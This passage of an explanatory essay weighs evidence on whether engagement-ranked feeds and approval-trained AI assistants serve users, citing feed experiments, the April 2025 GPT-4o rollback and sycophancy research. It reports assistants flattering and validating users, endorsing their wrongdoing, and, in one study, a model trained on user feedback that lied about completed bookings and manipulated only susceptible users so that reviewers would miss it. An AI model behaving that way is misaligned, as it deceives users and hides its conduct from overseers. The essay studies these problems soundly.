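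These experiments show that a company pursuing engagement can end up with less of it by relying on short tests. This is the closest thing to self-defeat in the conflict-of-interest view. But the company can fix the problem by running longer tests, even if it doesn't care about its users.

They don't show that everything bad for users is bad for the company in the long run. When adverts and notifications annoy people, they notice and know the cause. But someone who sleeps badly because they scroll until two in the morning may blame work, and will probably be back the next night. Even annoying listeners had some benefit for Pandora, because hearing more adverts led more of them to pay for the version without adverts.

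Companies' interests therefore overlap with those of their users mainly when users notice a problem and can easily leave. The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study may have noticed the problem, but leaving was hard because their friends were on the app. Lawsuits could bring the two sets of interests somewhat closer, but Meta's settlement with the states amounts to about a month of its revenue, which was about $200 billion in 2025.

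### What people choose and what they would give up

Defenders of these products find much of this criticism condescending. They think billions of people use feeds because they enjoy them, and that complaints about wasted time resemble earlier complaints about novels and television.

People who think users get what they want argue that choices are better evidence than surveys because choosing means giving something up. Watching a documentary takes up your evening, whereas telling a researcher that you would like to see more of them takes no effort and makes you sound thoughtful. Someone who has opened the same app every day for five years has also had plenty of chances to find out what it is like, and probably knows better than a regulator whether it suits them.

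People also ask for a lot of money to give these services up. In large choice experiments published in 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers found that the typical American would need about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, $1,200 to go without online video and $320 to go without social media. Those choices were mostly hypothetical, but the researchers also paid some people to leave Facebook for a month, and the median price was $38 in 2017. Since most of these services are free, the typical user seems to be getting a very good deal.

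The figures for search engines and maps are hard to dispute. Those for social media are less convincing because, as the students' answers suggest, part of the money people ask for is compensation for being left out while everyone else stays. People also tend to ask for more money to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. And $320 a year is less than a dollar a day, which is a small amount for something many people use for hours.

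### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Assistants may provide a better case for the defence. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model that many people found warmer, from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested loudly. Some said GPT-5 was curt and no good for creative writing, and others said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. People again organised petitions and posted under the slogan "keep4o". The model's remaining users were a small minority, but 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still hundreds of thousands of people. Only subscribers could choose GPT-4o by then, so its share among them must have been higher.

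These users chose GPT-4o, paid for it, and campaigned to keep it when they had time to think about it. Their revealed and stated preferences agreed, unlike those of someone who keeps scrolling and wishes they had gone to bed. A critic therefore can't object that the company served their impulses over their considered judgment, and has to make the much more paternalistic claim that they were wrong about what was good for them.

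Optimising for user satisfaction could still undermine it. Nadia might defend the assistant because she believes its praise of her novel, and someone who relies on an assistant for marriage advice may not find out for years whether the advice was good. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the update was too sycophantic. Several families also sued the company that year, alleging that the model had contributed to suicides. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

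The protests also don't show which of GPT-4o's qualities people missed. A model can be warm without flattering its users, so those who asked for GPT-4o back may have wanted the warmth and put up with the flattery, or they may have enjoyed both. We can't tell which from their preference, because they were choosing between two whole models.

The conflict-of-interest view doesn't explain the episode very well either. A company that cared only about keeping people attached is unlikely to have withdrawn the model they were most attached to, though it might have done so to cut running costs or avoid more lawsuits.

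### Which self to believe

Critics who argue that feeds exploit people usually assume that the reflective self is the real one, as Kleinberg and colleagues do in their model. Defenders of people's choices reply that this assumption needs an argument.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden make a version of this point in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They criticise economists who write as if each person contained a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Suppose Joe takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front, and fruit when the fruit is. Joe needn't have made a mistake in reasoning, as he just finds whatever is in front of him more appealing. If economists ask which he would choose if he reasoned perfectly, there may be no hidden preference to discover.

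The reflective self can also be wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn concludes on reflection that he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and then can't bring himself to do it. Philosophers often use the scene as an example of an impulse that is better than the person's considered judgement. Similarly, someone brought up to think leisure is laziness might regret every comedy they watch, but it would be odd to say their real self hates comedies.

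If neither self is automatically the real one, replacing a person's choices with what they *ought* to want starts to look like paternalism, which means interfering with someone for their own good without their agreement. A company that showed everyone documentaries because experts approve of them would be paternalistic. The Commission's request that TikTok give more weight to what users explicitly ask for is much less so, since users could ask for dance videos. New Mexico's time limit is plainly paternalistic, but it applies to children, and most people accept some paternalism towards them. The argument from experience is also weaker for children, since the two teenagers in the autumn trial said they had started using YouTube as early as age three.

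Critics can reply that the reflective self doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose someone wants to be asleep by eleven, both at six that evening and looking back at eight the next morning, and wants another video only at eleven. One night of regret might just be a bad mood, but if it happens most nights and they can predict it at dinner, it looks more like evidence of a problem. Defenders might answer that how long the person holds each preference isn't decisive, because they enjoy the videos at eleven and have forgotten by breakfast how funny they were.

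People who pay to restrict themselves are harder to dismiss. Some buy apps that block other apps, and participants in an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song were willing to pay a few dollars for a tool that limited their phone use. Anyone who thinks that choices reveal what people want has to count these choices too. But someone can value an app at $38 a month and also pay $4 to use it less, so these choices don't show that people would rather have no feed at all.

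A defender can accept this and say that people who want limits are free to set them, so anyone who doesn't set them must be happy without them. That would be a good answer if the limits worked, but the Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok's time-management tools are too easy to dismiss to help people much. A company that makes money from viewing time also has little reason to build better ones.

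## Evidence from feeds: do engagement, satisfaction and wellbeing come apart?

Whether engagement ranking shows people what they say they want is a separate question from whether it lowers their wellbeing, and it could easily do well on one and badly on the other. Critics and defenders of feeds treat the two as one question when they argue about whether engagement ranking is good or bad for people.

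### Asking people about individual tweets

Angry posts often get a lot of engagement, but that doesn't show that ranking spreads them, because people may have chosen to follow angry accounts. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the algorithm's effect from users' own choices. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which is what a chronological feed would show.

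Participants then saw all these tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If they thought a tweet was political, they also rated its leaning and how it made them feel about each side, and said whether it expressed hostility to the author's political opponents.

The table gives the main differences between the two feeds in standard deviations. The last column converts each difference into the rough chance that a random tweet from the algorithm's feed would score higher than a random tweet from the chronological feed, where 50% means no difference.

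| Rating | Difference (SD) | Chance the algorithm's tweet scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | 63% |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 | 57% |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | 58% |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | 53% |
| Reader wants tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 | 52% |
| Reader wants tweets like it (political tweets) | −0.18 | 45% |

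Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. The algorithm's political tweets also made readers feel worse about the other side and slightly better about their own. The researchers had expected the algorithm's tweets to leave people happier and less angry, because Twitter tests changes partly by whether users come back. People did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

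Twitter's internal tests had already found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. So ranking raised engagement but hardly raised how much people wanted the tweets, and for political tweets it did worse than the chronological feed. It presumably did better with non-political tweets, because its overall rating was still slightly higher. That small gain is unimpressive, because a chronological feed doesn't select tweets for quality, and the algorithm could choose from far beyond the accounts a person followed.

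Some of the gap may come from people giving survey answers that make them look good. But people rated the political tweets in their chronological feed more favourably than the ones the algorithm picked, so they would have to be embarrassed specifically by the algorithm's picks.

### Ranking by what people ask for

Milli and her co-authors also simulated a feed based on the survey answers. They took the twenty or so tweets each person had rated, scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's feed, this one contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisan hostility.

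The fall in hostility was one-sided. The simulated feed had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the opponents were about as common as before. People seem to have objected mainly to hostility towards their own side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, the feed was much less hostile and didn't show people more tweets from their own side.

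This was an exploratory analysis of a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. The pool may have contained few polite tweets from the other side. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the analysis can't show whether people would still like it after a month.

Twitter's algorithm aimed at engagement, so its poor record on satisfaction is what one would expect if the company measured the wrong thing or didn't much care. Testing the paradox of hedonism would require ranking a feed by satisfaction and seeing whether satisfaction falls. The closest evidence comes from companies' own experience. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using people's answers about individual posts in ranking can make them more likely to keep using the service. This is only mild evidence against the paradox, because companies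 still give these answers little weight and retention is itself a form of engagement.

### Likes, replies and values

A person's general values are another indication of what they want. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) describe the study of 715 American X users whose feeds favoured posts that clashed with their values. They asked users about 19 values from a standard psychological scale, including tradition, achievement and caring, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts.

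They then compared each person's ranking of the values with a ranking by how often the values appeared in posts from accounts the person followed, and another by how much X's algorithm promoted them from among those posts. The average correlation was 0.30 for the first and −0.15 for the second, on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). People had chosen accounts whose posts broadly matched their values, but the algorithm tended to favour the posts that matched them less.

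For instance, posts about tradition and following rules were more likely to reach the For You feed, while posts about caring and dependability were less likely to. Most people rank caring for those close to them very highly, so a feed that demotes posts about it will conflict with almost everyone's values to some extent. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04), so X's algorithm may not be misaligned with their values.

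*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* found that the correlation between value-based and engagement feeds was close to zero on average but varied widely, from −0.57 to 0.67, so engagement ranking sometimes matched people's values fairly well.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause much of the problem. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, yet Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with an infuriating post could therefore be shown more infuriating posts and argue with those too.

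The evidence for this loop is thin. The analysis of personal engagement used 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. The researchers say the explanation still needs an experimental test. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* goes further than the paper, stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The researchers found no such pattern for likes and reposts, which make up most engagement.

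A statement by X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), gives the explanation some support. Bier said the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", meaning posts written to provoke. In July X began multiplying that prediction by 15 when the post came from a friend, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If so, X improved the feed while still ranking by engagement. Replies to friends are usually part of a conversation, while replies to a stranger's provocation often aren't, so X needed to distinguish between them more than it needed to stop counting replies.

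However, a feed can clash with someone's values without leaving them dissatisfied. Someone who cares deeply about nature may still open X to read about football, and a feed full of posts about forests would bore them.

### Two attempts to build a better feed

Around the 2024 American election, two teams gave people redesigned feeds to use for weeks or months, and they got different results.

William Brady and colleagues ran one of these experiments on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extreme users by pushing down accounts that post constantly. The engagement feed showed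 about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the post-election increase at 57.3% for political posts alone.

The redesigned feed contained less toxic content than the engagement feed throughout, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Kellogg Insight, a Northwestern University publication, describes the redesign as only reducing the prominence of overamplified accounts, whereas the university itself says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If Kellogg Insight is right, a feed can become much less hostile without anyone having to decide which posts are acceptable.

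The experiment is good evidence that people don't need outrage to enjoy a feed. It is weaker evidence that engagement and enjoyment diverge, because people with the engagement feed didn't post, like or share significantly more than the others. A large company's algorithm, trained on far more data, would probably be better at getting people to do so. Bluesky's users also lean left, so many of them may have been upset after that election and glad to see less about it.

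*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer experiment with less encouraging results for users. For up to six months, 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X in desktop browsers saw either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives designed mostly to reduce political hostility. Two alternatives reordered posts to favour qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also pushed down insults and outrage. The other three added news from reliable outlets, posts that challenge stereotypes about each party, or political posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable.

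Taken together, the alternatives slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. But people also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, on questions such as whether they had recently learned something useful, had a meaningful connection with someone, or seen something that affected them negatively. The feeds with added news and with challenges to stereotypes caused most of this decline. They added or substituted posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow, and reading the news can be upsetting.

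The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones didn't significantly worsen people's experiences, which fits the Bluesky result reasonably well. People don't seem to miss the worst posts much, but they may mind someone else deciding what they should read instead. A feed ranked by a researcher's idea of what is good for society, rather than by engagement, isn't necessarily closer to what its users want.

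The changes also reduced daily use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by about 19 seconds on X. These are tiny amounts, but the increase suggests that X's algorithm wasn't keeping people on the site for as long as it could. A change to a feed can sometimes improve it by both the company's commercial standards and someone else's.

### Wellbeing when only the ranking changes

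Testing whether ranking affects wellbeing requires changing the ranking and leaving the rest of the product alone. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did this in the summer of 2023 for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They randomly assigned active American users of X to its ranked or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

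Ranking made people use X more. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, 82% of people assigned to the ranked feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The ranked feed also moved their political opinions in a conservative direction. Neither switch had a significant effect on wellbeing, which was 0.03 standard deviations lower for people who switched to the ranked feed and 0.01 lower for people who switched away from it.

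The study could have missed a small effect. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published p-values for switching the algorithm on runs from a harm of about 0.10 standard deviations to a benefit of about 0.04. The interval for switching it off is narrower, because three times as many people started on the ranked feed, and it excludes a benefit of more than about 0.03. However, people who switched the algorithm off kept following accounts they had found through it, so the more precise estimate doesn't measure the effect of never having used a ranked feed.

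In a better-known experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election and compared them with users who kept the ranked one. The chronological users spent considerably less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, although on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes and hostility to the other party didn't detectably change. This result undermines some claims about ranking and polarisation, but the published outcomes were political, so they give little evidence about whether people were happier.

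Stray and colleagues measured wellbeing by asking how often people felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. Their alternative rankings made no significant difference to the answers. The test was fairly demanding because it lasted for months, but it covered only desktop browsers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. Changing the desktop feed may not do much for someone who still spends the evening scrolling through the usual feed on their phone.

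Taken with the Twitter audit, these results suggest that a feed can make people angrier while they read it without making them noticeably less happy over several weeks. Anger at a tweet often fades within minutes, and the same feed also made people slightly happier. Whether someone wakes up feeling rested probably depends mostly on things unrelated to the order of posts.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram altogether

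Most studies that do find effects on wellbeing involve paying people to leave a platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent watching television alone or seeing friends and family. Their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and used Facebook less for some weeks after the experiment ended.

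*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger deactivation experiment, run in 2020 with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Because both groups were asked to deactivate, both knew the study was about deactivation, and comparing them measures the effect of the five extra weeks.

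At the end, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the previous four weeks. The longer break improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result no longer met the researchers' threshold for significance after they adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

These effects are small. Participants answered on a five-step scale from "never" to "all of the time". If answers typically vary by about one step, a change of 0.060 standard deviations is like one person in 17 moving up a step, perhaps from "sometimes" to "often" happy, while the other 16 stay the same. The average psychological intervention in a large review raised wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations, so staying off Facebook did a bit over a fifth as much, which is still respectable for something that requires no therapist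 and saves time.

Some people may benefit much more than others. The Facebook effect seemed to come mainly from people over 35, and was larger among undecided voters and people without a degree. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women aged 18 to 24. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, and with enough subgroups some will differ by chance. These differences are therefore more useful as suggestions for the next experiment than as findings.

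These numbers don't isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because people who deactivate Facebook also lose their friends' holiday photos, the adverts, the birthday reminders, the local parents' group and the like counts. Losing any of these could make them happier or unhappier. If envy of other people's holidays makes users unhappy, for example, a chronological feed would still show them the photos.

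Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times in 2004 and 2005, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. Facebook had no news feed then, so engagement ranking can't have been responsible. Students had to look up one another's profiles themselves, and that was apparently enough for them to compare themselves unfavourably with their classmates. But Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook has changed so much since then that its effects could now be quite different.

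The measured effect of quitting an app also depends on what people do instead. Phone data from the 2020 experiment showed that people spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other apps. The Instagram result therefore mainly compares Instagram with other apps on people's phones, some of which also ranked posts by engagement. If all such apps are slightly bad for people, switching from one to another would hide most of the harm.

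The table sets these results beside those from X. Positive numbers mean that people's wellbeing improved.

| Study | Change | Length | Effect on wellbeing (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to ranked feed on X | 7 weeks | −0.03, not significant |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to chronological feed on X | 7 weeks | −0.01, not significant |
| Allcott and co-authors (2020) | Leaving Facebook | 4 weeks | +0.09 |
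| Allcott and colleagues | Leaving Facebook | 6 weeks instead of 1 | +0.060 |
| Allcott and colleagues | Leaving Instagram | 6 weeks instead of 1 | +0.041, significant only before adjustment |

### How much use people would rather avoid

People may use these products more than they want to even if the effects on their mood are small. Someone can spend an hour every evening watching videos, feel fine, and still wish they had practised the piano instead.

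Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated how common this is in *Digital Addiction* (2022), the experiment in which participants were willing to pay for a tool that limited their phone use. About 2,000 Americans installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some could set time limits for the following day. They weren't paid to set limits and could ignore the tool, but on average it cut their use by about 16% over twelve weeks. The researchers paid another group to use their phones less for three weeks. That group still used the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit.

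The researchers then fitted these results to a model in which people find the apps more tempting in the moment than they would like to, much as an impulsive self overrides a reflective one in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. They estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or about 45 minutes a day for someone who spends two and a half hours a day on these apps.

This is probably the best available estimate of how far engagement overstates what people want. If nearly a third of use comes from lapses of self-control, a company that treats every minute as a sign of satisfaction is substantially mistaken. But more than two thirds of use is time that people would choose in advance, which fits badly with the idea that feeds mostly trap people. The figure also depends on the model's assumptions, and it covers whole apps and browsers, so it can't show how much ranking adds to the temptation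 that unranked media such as television also create.

### What small averages can hide

An average effect of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that nearly everyone feels very slightly better without Facebook, or that one user in ten feels better by 0.6 standard deviations, a large improvement, and everyone else feels the same. Researchers need a very large study, or a good guess about who is vulnerable, to distinguish between these possibilities. The main experiments on wellbeing also recruited adults, while most of the lawsuits against Meta and the other platforms concern harm to children and teenagers.

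Changing the feeds of a few thousand people also leaves everyone else's unchanged. If ranking has led journalists and politicians to write angrier posts, those posts appear in chronological feeds too, so comparing the two kinds of feed will understate ranking's effect. An experiment that changed the ranking for a whole country could show larger effects, or effects that disappear as people adapt.

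Allowing for these limits, there is fairly good evidence that engagement ranking gives people something other than what they say they want, at least for politics on Twitter and X. The ranked feed showed people more anger and hostility than they asked for, and it increased the time they spent much more than it increased their approval. But the failure is less sweeping than critics often suggest, since people still slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and some well-meant alternatives left them less satisfied.

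The case that engagement ranking lowers wellbeing is much weaker. Leaving Facebook makes adults slightly happier on average, and leaving Instagram may too, but nobody has shown that the ranking is the reason. The experiments that changed only the ranking found no significant effect on wellbeing, though they can't rule out an effect about as large as that of leaving Facebook.

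## Evidence from assistants: does what pleases users now serve them later?

An assistant's developers can ask people whether they liked an answer, which ought to be a better guide to what they want than the views and clicks that feed developers mostly have to rely on. In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' feedback on answers more influence over ChatGPT, and had to undo the change within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

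OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once. Some reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and the weight on each signal affects how the model behaves.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes they together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

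Here is a made-up example of how a modest shift in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while users rate the flattering one 0.6 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the candid answer scores 0.12 higher overall (0.24 − 0.12). If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.06 higher (0.24 − 0.18). With the same penalty strength of 0.1 as in the business plan example, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer ends up giving the flattering one 23% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second.

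The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. The company trusted the users' positive response and released the update on 24 and 25 April.

Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

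OpenAI had wanted ChatGPT's personality to feel more intuitive and effective, but ended up with answers it called supportive and disingenuous. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This response makes sense if satisfaction is a reasonable aim and a thumbs-up is a poor measure of it.

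The episode would be a case of the paradox of hedonism only if trying to please people had left them less pleased, and OpenAI hasn't published figures that could show this. Many users mocked the model in public, and OpenAI acknowledged that sycophancy can be uncomfortable and unsettling, so the flattery evidently put some people off once they noticed it. But people in the A/B test apparently liked the model, and neither account mentions a fall in ratings after the release.

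### Why training on approval produces sycophancy

Researchers had described this problem well before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found that five leading assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them, and gave kinder feedback on a text if the user said they liked it. In data where people had picked the better of two answers, they were more likely, other things being equal, to pick one that matched the user's stated views. Human raters and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

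Approval is only one cause of sycophancy. In the same research, optimising harder for a reward model's scores increased some kinds of sycophancy but reduced others, and the model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. That early sycophancy isn't very surprising, because people often agree with each other in the text that models learn from.

Developers rely on immediate approval largely because the alternatives are slow. If someone leaves their job on an assistant's advice and regrets it six months later, the developers probably won't hear about it, and if they do, they may not know which of several hundred replies led to the decision. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a credit-assignment problem and argues that training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues,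 2026) makes a similar argument about training that assumes people's immediate preferences are a good guide to what will benefit them later.

Training on users' own feedback can also produce behaviour worse than general flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model to get good ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy and booking tickets. The model learned to encourage harmful habits and to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it hadn't.

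In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation. The model learned to recognise and manipulate these users while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else, so a developer who read a random sample of its conversations could easily miss the manipulation. However, another AI played the users, and the researchers had made some of them gullible. The experiment therefore shows that this training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products.

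### What people do after one flattering conversation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily 11 models took the user's side. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average. The models also responded to statements about potentially harmful behaviour, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Of the replies that clearly took a side, 47% endorsed the behaviour.

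The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. The supportive version endorsed people about as often as leading commercial models do. On a seven-point scale, people who got the supportive version were about 1 point more convinced that they had been right, and about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, than people who got the disapproving one. They also rated its replies about 0.5 points higher for quality and were about 0.6 points more inclined to use it again. Training on ratings or return visits will therefore tend to produce more replies that discourage people from apologising.

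Another of the experiments is relevant to Nadia and her novel. Participants received written advice, and some were told it came from a person and others that it came from an AI. They trusted the advice less if they thought an AI had written it, but it affected their judgement just as much. Participants also often described sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest. Many people seem not to recognise flattery, which weakens the argument that it defeats itself because people see through it.

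The comparison may overstate the effect of sycophancy. The other AI actively disapproved of what people had done, so the difference between the two groups could come partly from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral AI because people tended to interpret neutral replies as mild support. The experiment also doesn't show that users' own lives went worse, because it measured intentions and some of the harm would fall on whoever doesn't get an apology.

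Sycophancy can also mislead someone who reasons perfectly well. Suppose a user is trying to guess a rule that selects some of the numbers from 1 to 100. They suspect "multiples of ten", which covers 10 numbers, but the rule is really "even numbers", which covers 50. If examples were drawn at random from the numbers that fit the true rule, any particular multiple of ten would be five times as likely under the first rule as under the second, so the user should multiply the odds of "multiples of ten" by five each time they see one. After 20, 50 and 90, the odds have risen 125-fold. But if a chatbot chose these examples to fit the user's guess, they are no evidence for it.

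*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) develops this idea formally and tests it with people trying to discover a rule. A popular chatbot's default behaviour had much the same effect as deliberately giving people confirming evidence. Participants became more confident but got no closer to the truth.

Students can also misjudge how much an assistant has taught them. In a 2025 paper, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues describe an experiment in which high school students in Turkey practised maths with or without GPT-4. Compared with students who had no access, those with an ordinary chat version did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it, and they didn't realise they had learned less. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The ordinary version didn't flatter anyone, so an assistant can give people what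 they ask for and set them back without being sycophantic.

### How users rate conversations that may harm them

Experiments can't show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, working with Anthropic, used AI to analyse 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Examples include confirming someone's belief that people are persecuting them, or writing a whole message to a partner for the user to send unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

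Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than other conversations. However, their ratings were below average when there were signs that the assistant had already distorted their actions or value judgements, such as when someone said they regretted sending a message it had drafted. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

This compares approval before and after the consequences arrive fairly directly, and suggests that people often revise their opinion when they can see what went wrong. But it doesn't follow the same people over time, and users who rate conversations may be unusual. Someone who acted on bad advice and never came back wouldn't appear in the ratings.

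### Three weeks of being agreed with

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when people talk to a sycophantic AI repeatedly. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to four groups. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations over three weeks with a version of GPT-4o that, depending on the group, agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The fourth group had no conversations with the AI. The conversations were about situations in which agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

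People who used the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it, found it more helpful, and felt better after talking to it than people who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

The researchers think the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. People with smaller gaps tended to be less satisfied with their social lives. In another of the study's experiments, people who had just discussed a problem with the sycophantic AI expected that it would take more effort to make a friend or relative understand it. They also felt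 less need to talk about it further.

This looks somewhat like the paradox of hedonism, because something that makes people feel good seems to reduce the pleasure they get elsewhere. But they felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks, so its developers would have had no reason to think anything was wrong.

The drop in social satisfaction was less than a fifth of a point, on a measure the researchers had preregistered as exploratory, and the groups didn't differ in mood. A follow-up with 1,099 people also casts some doubt on how to interpret Cheng and colleagues' results. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI were no more likely to blame the other person than people who had talked to a neutral one. The two studies addressed different questions, but this is the result one would expect if disapproval had produced part of the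 earlier effect.

In a final experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%, well above the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. By contrast, *Designed to Agree* describes a survey in which people said they wanted more challenge and correction from chatbots. The same person could have both preferences, since it is easier to want criticism in general than to enjoy it just after describing a personal conflict.

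### Liking it less and missing it more

Besides being sycophantic, an assistant can please people by being friendly, sharing feelings it claims to have, and acting as though it cares about the relationship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied this behaviour in two trials with 3,534 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

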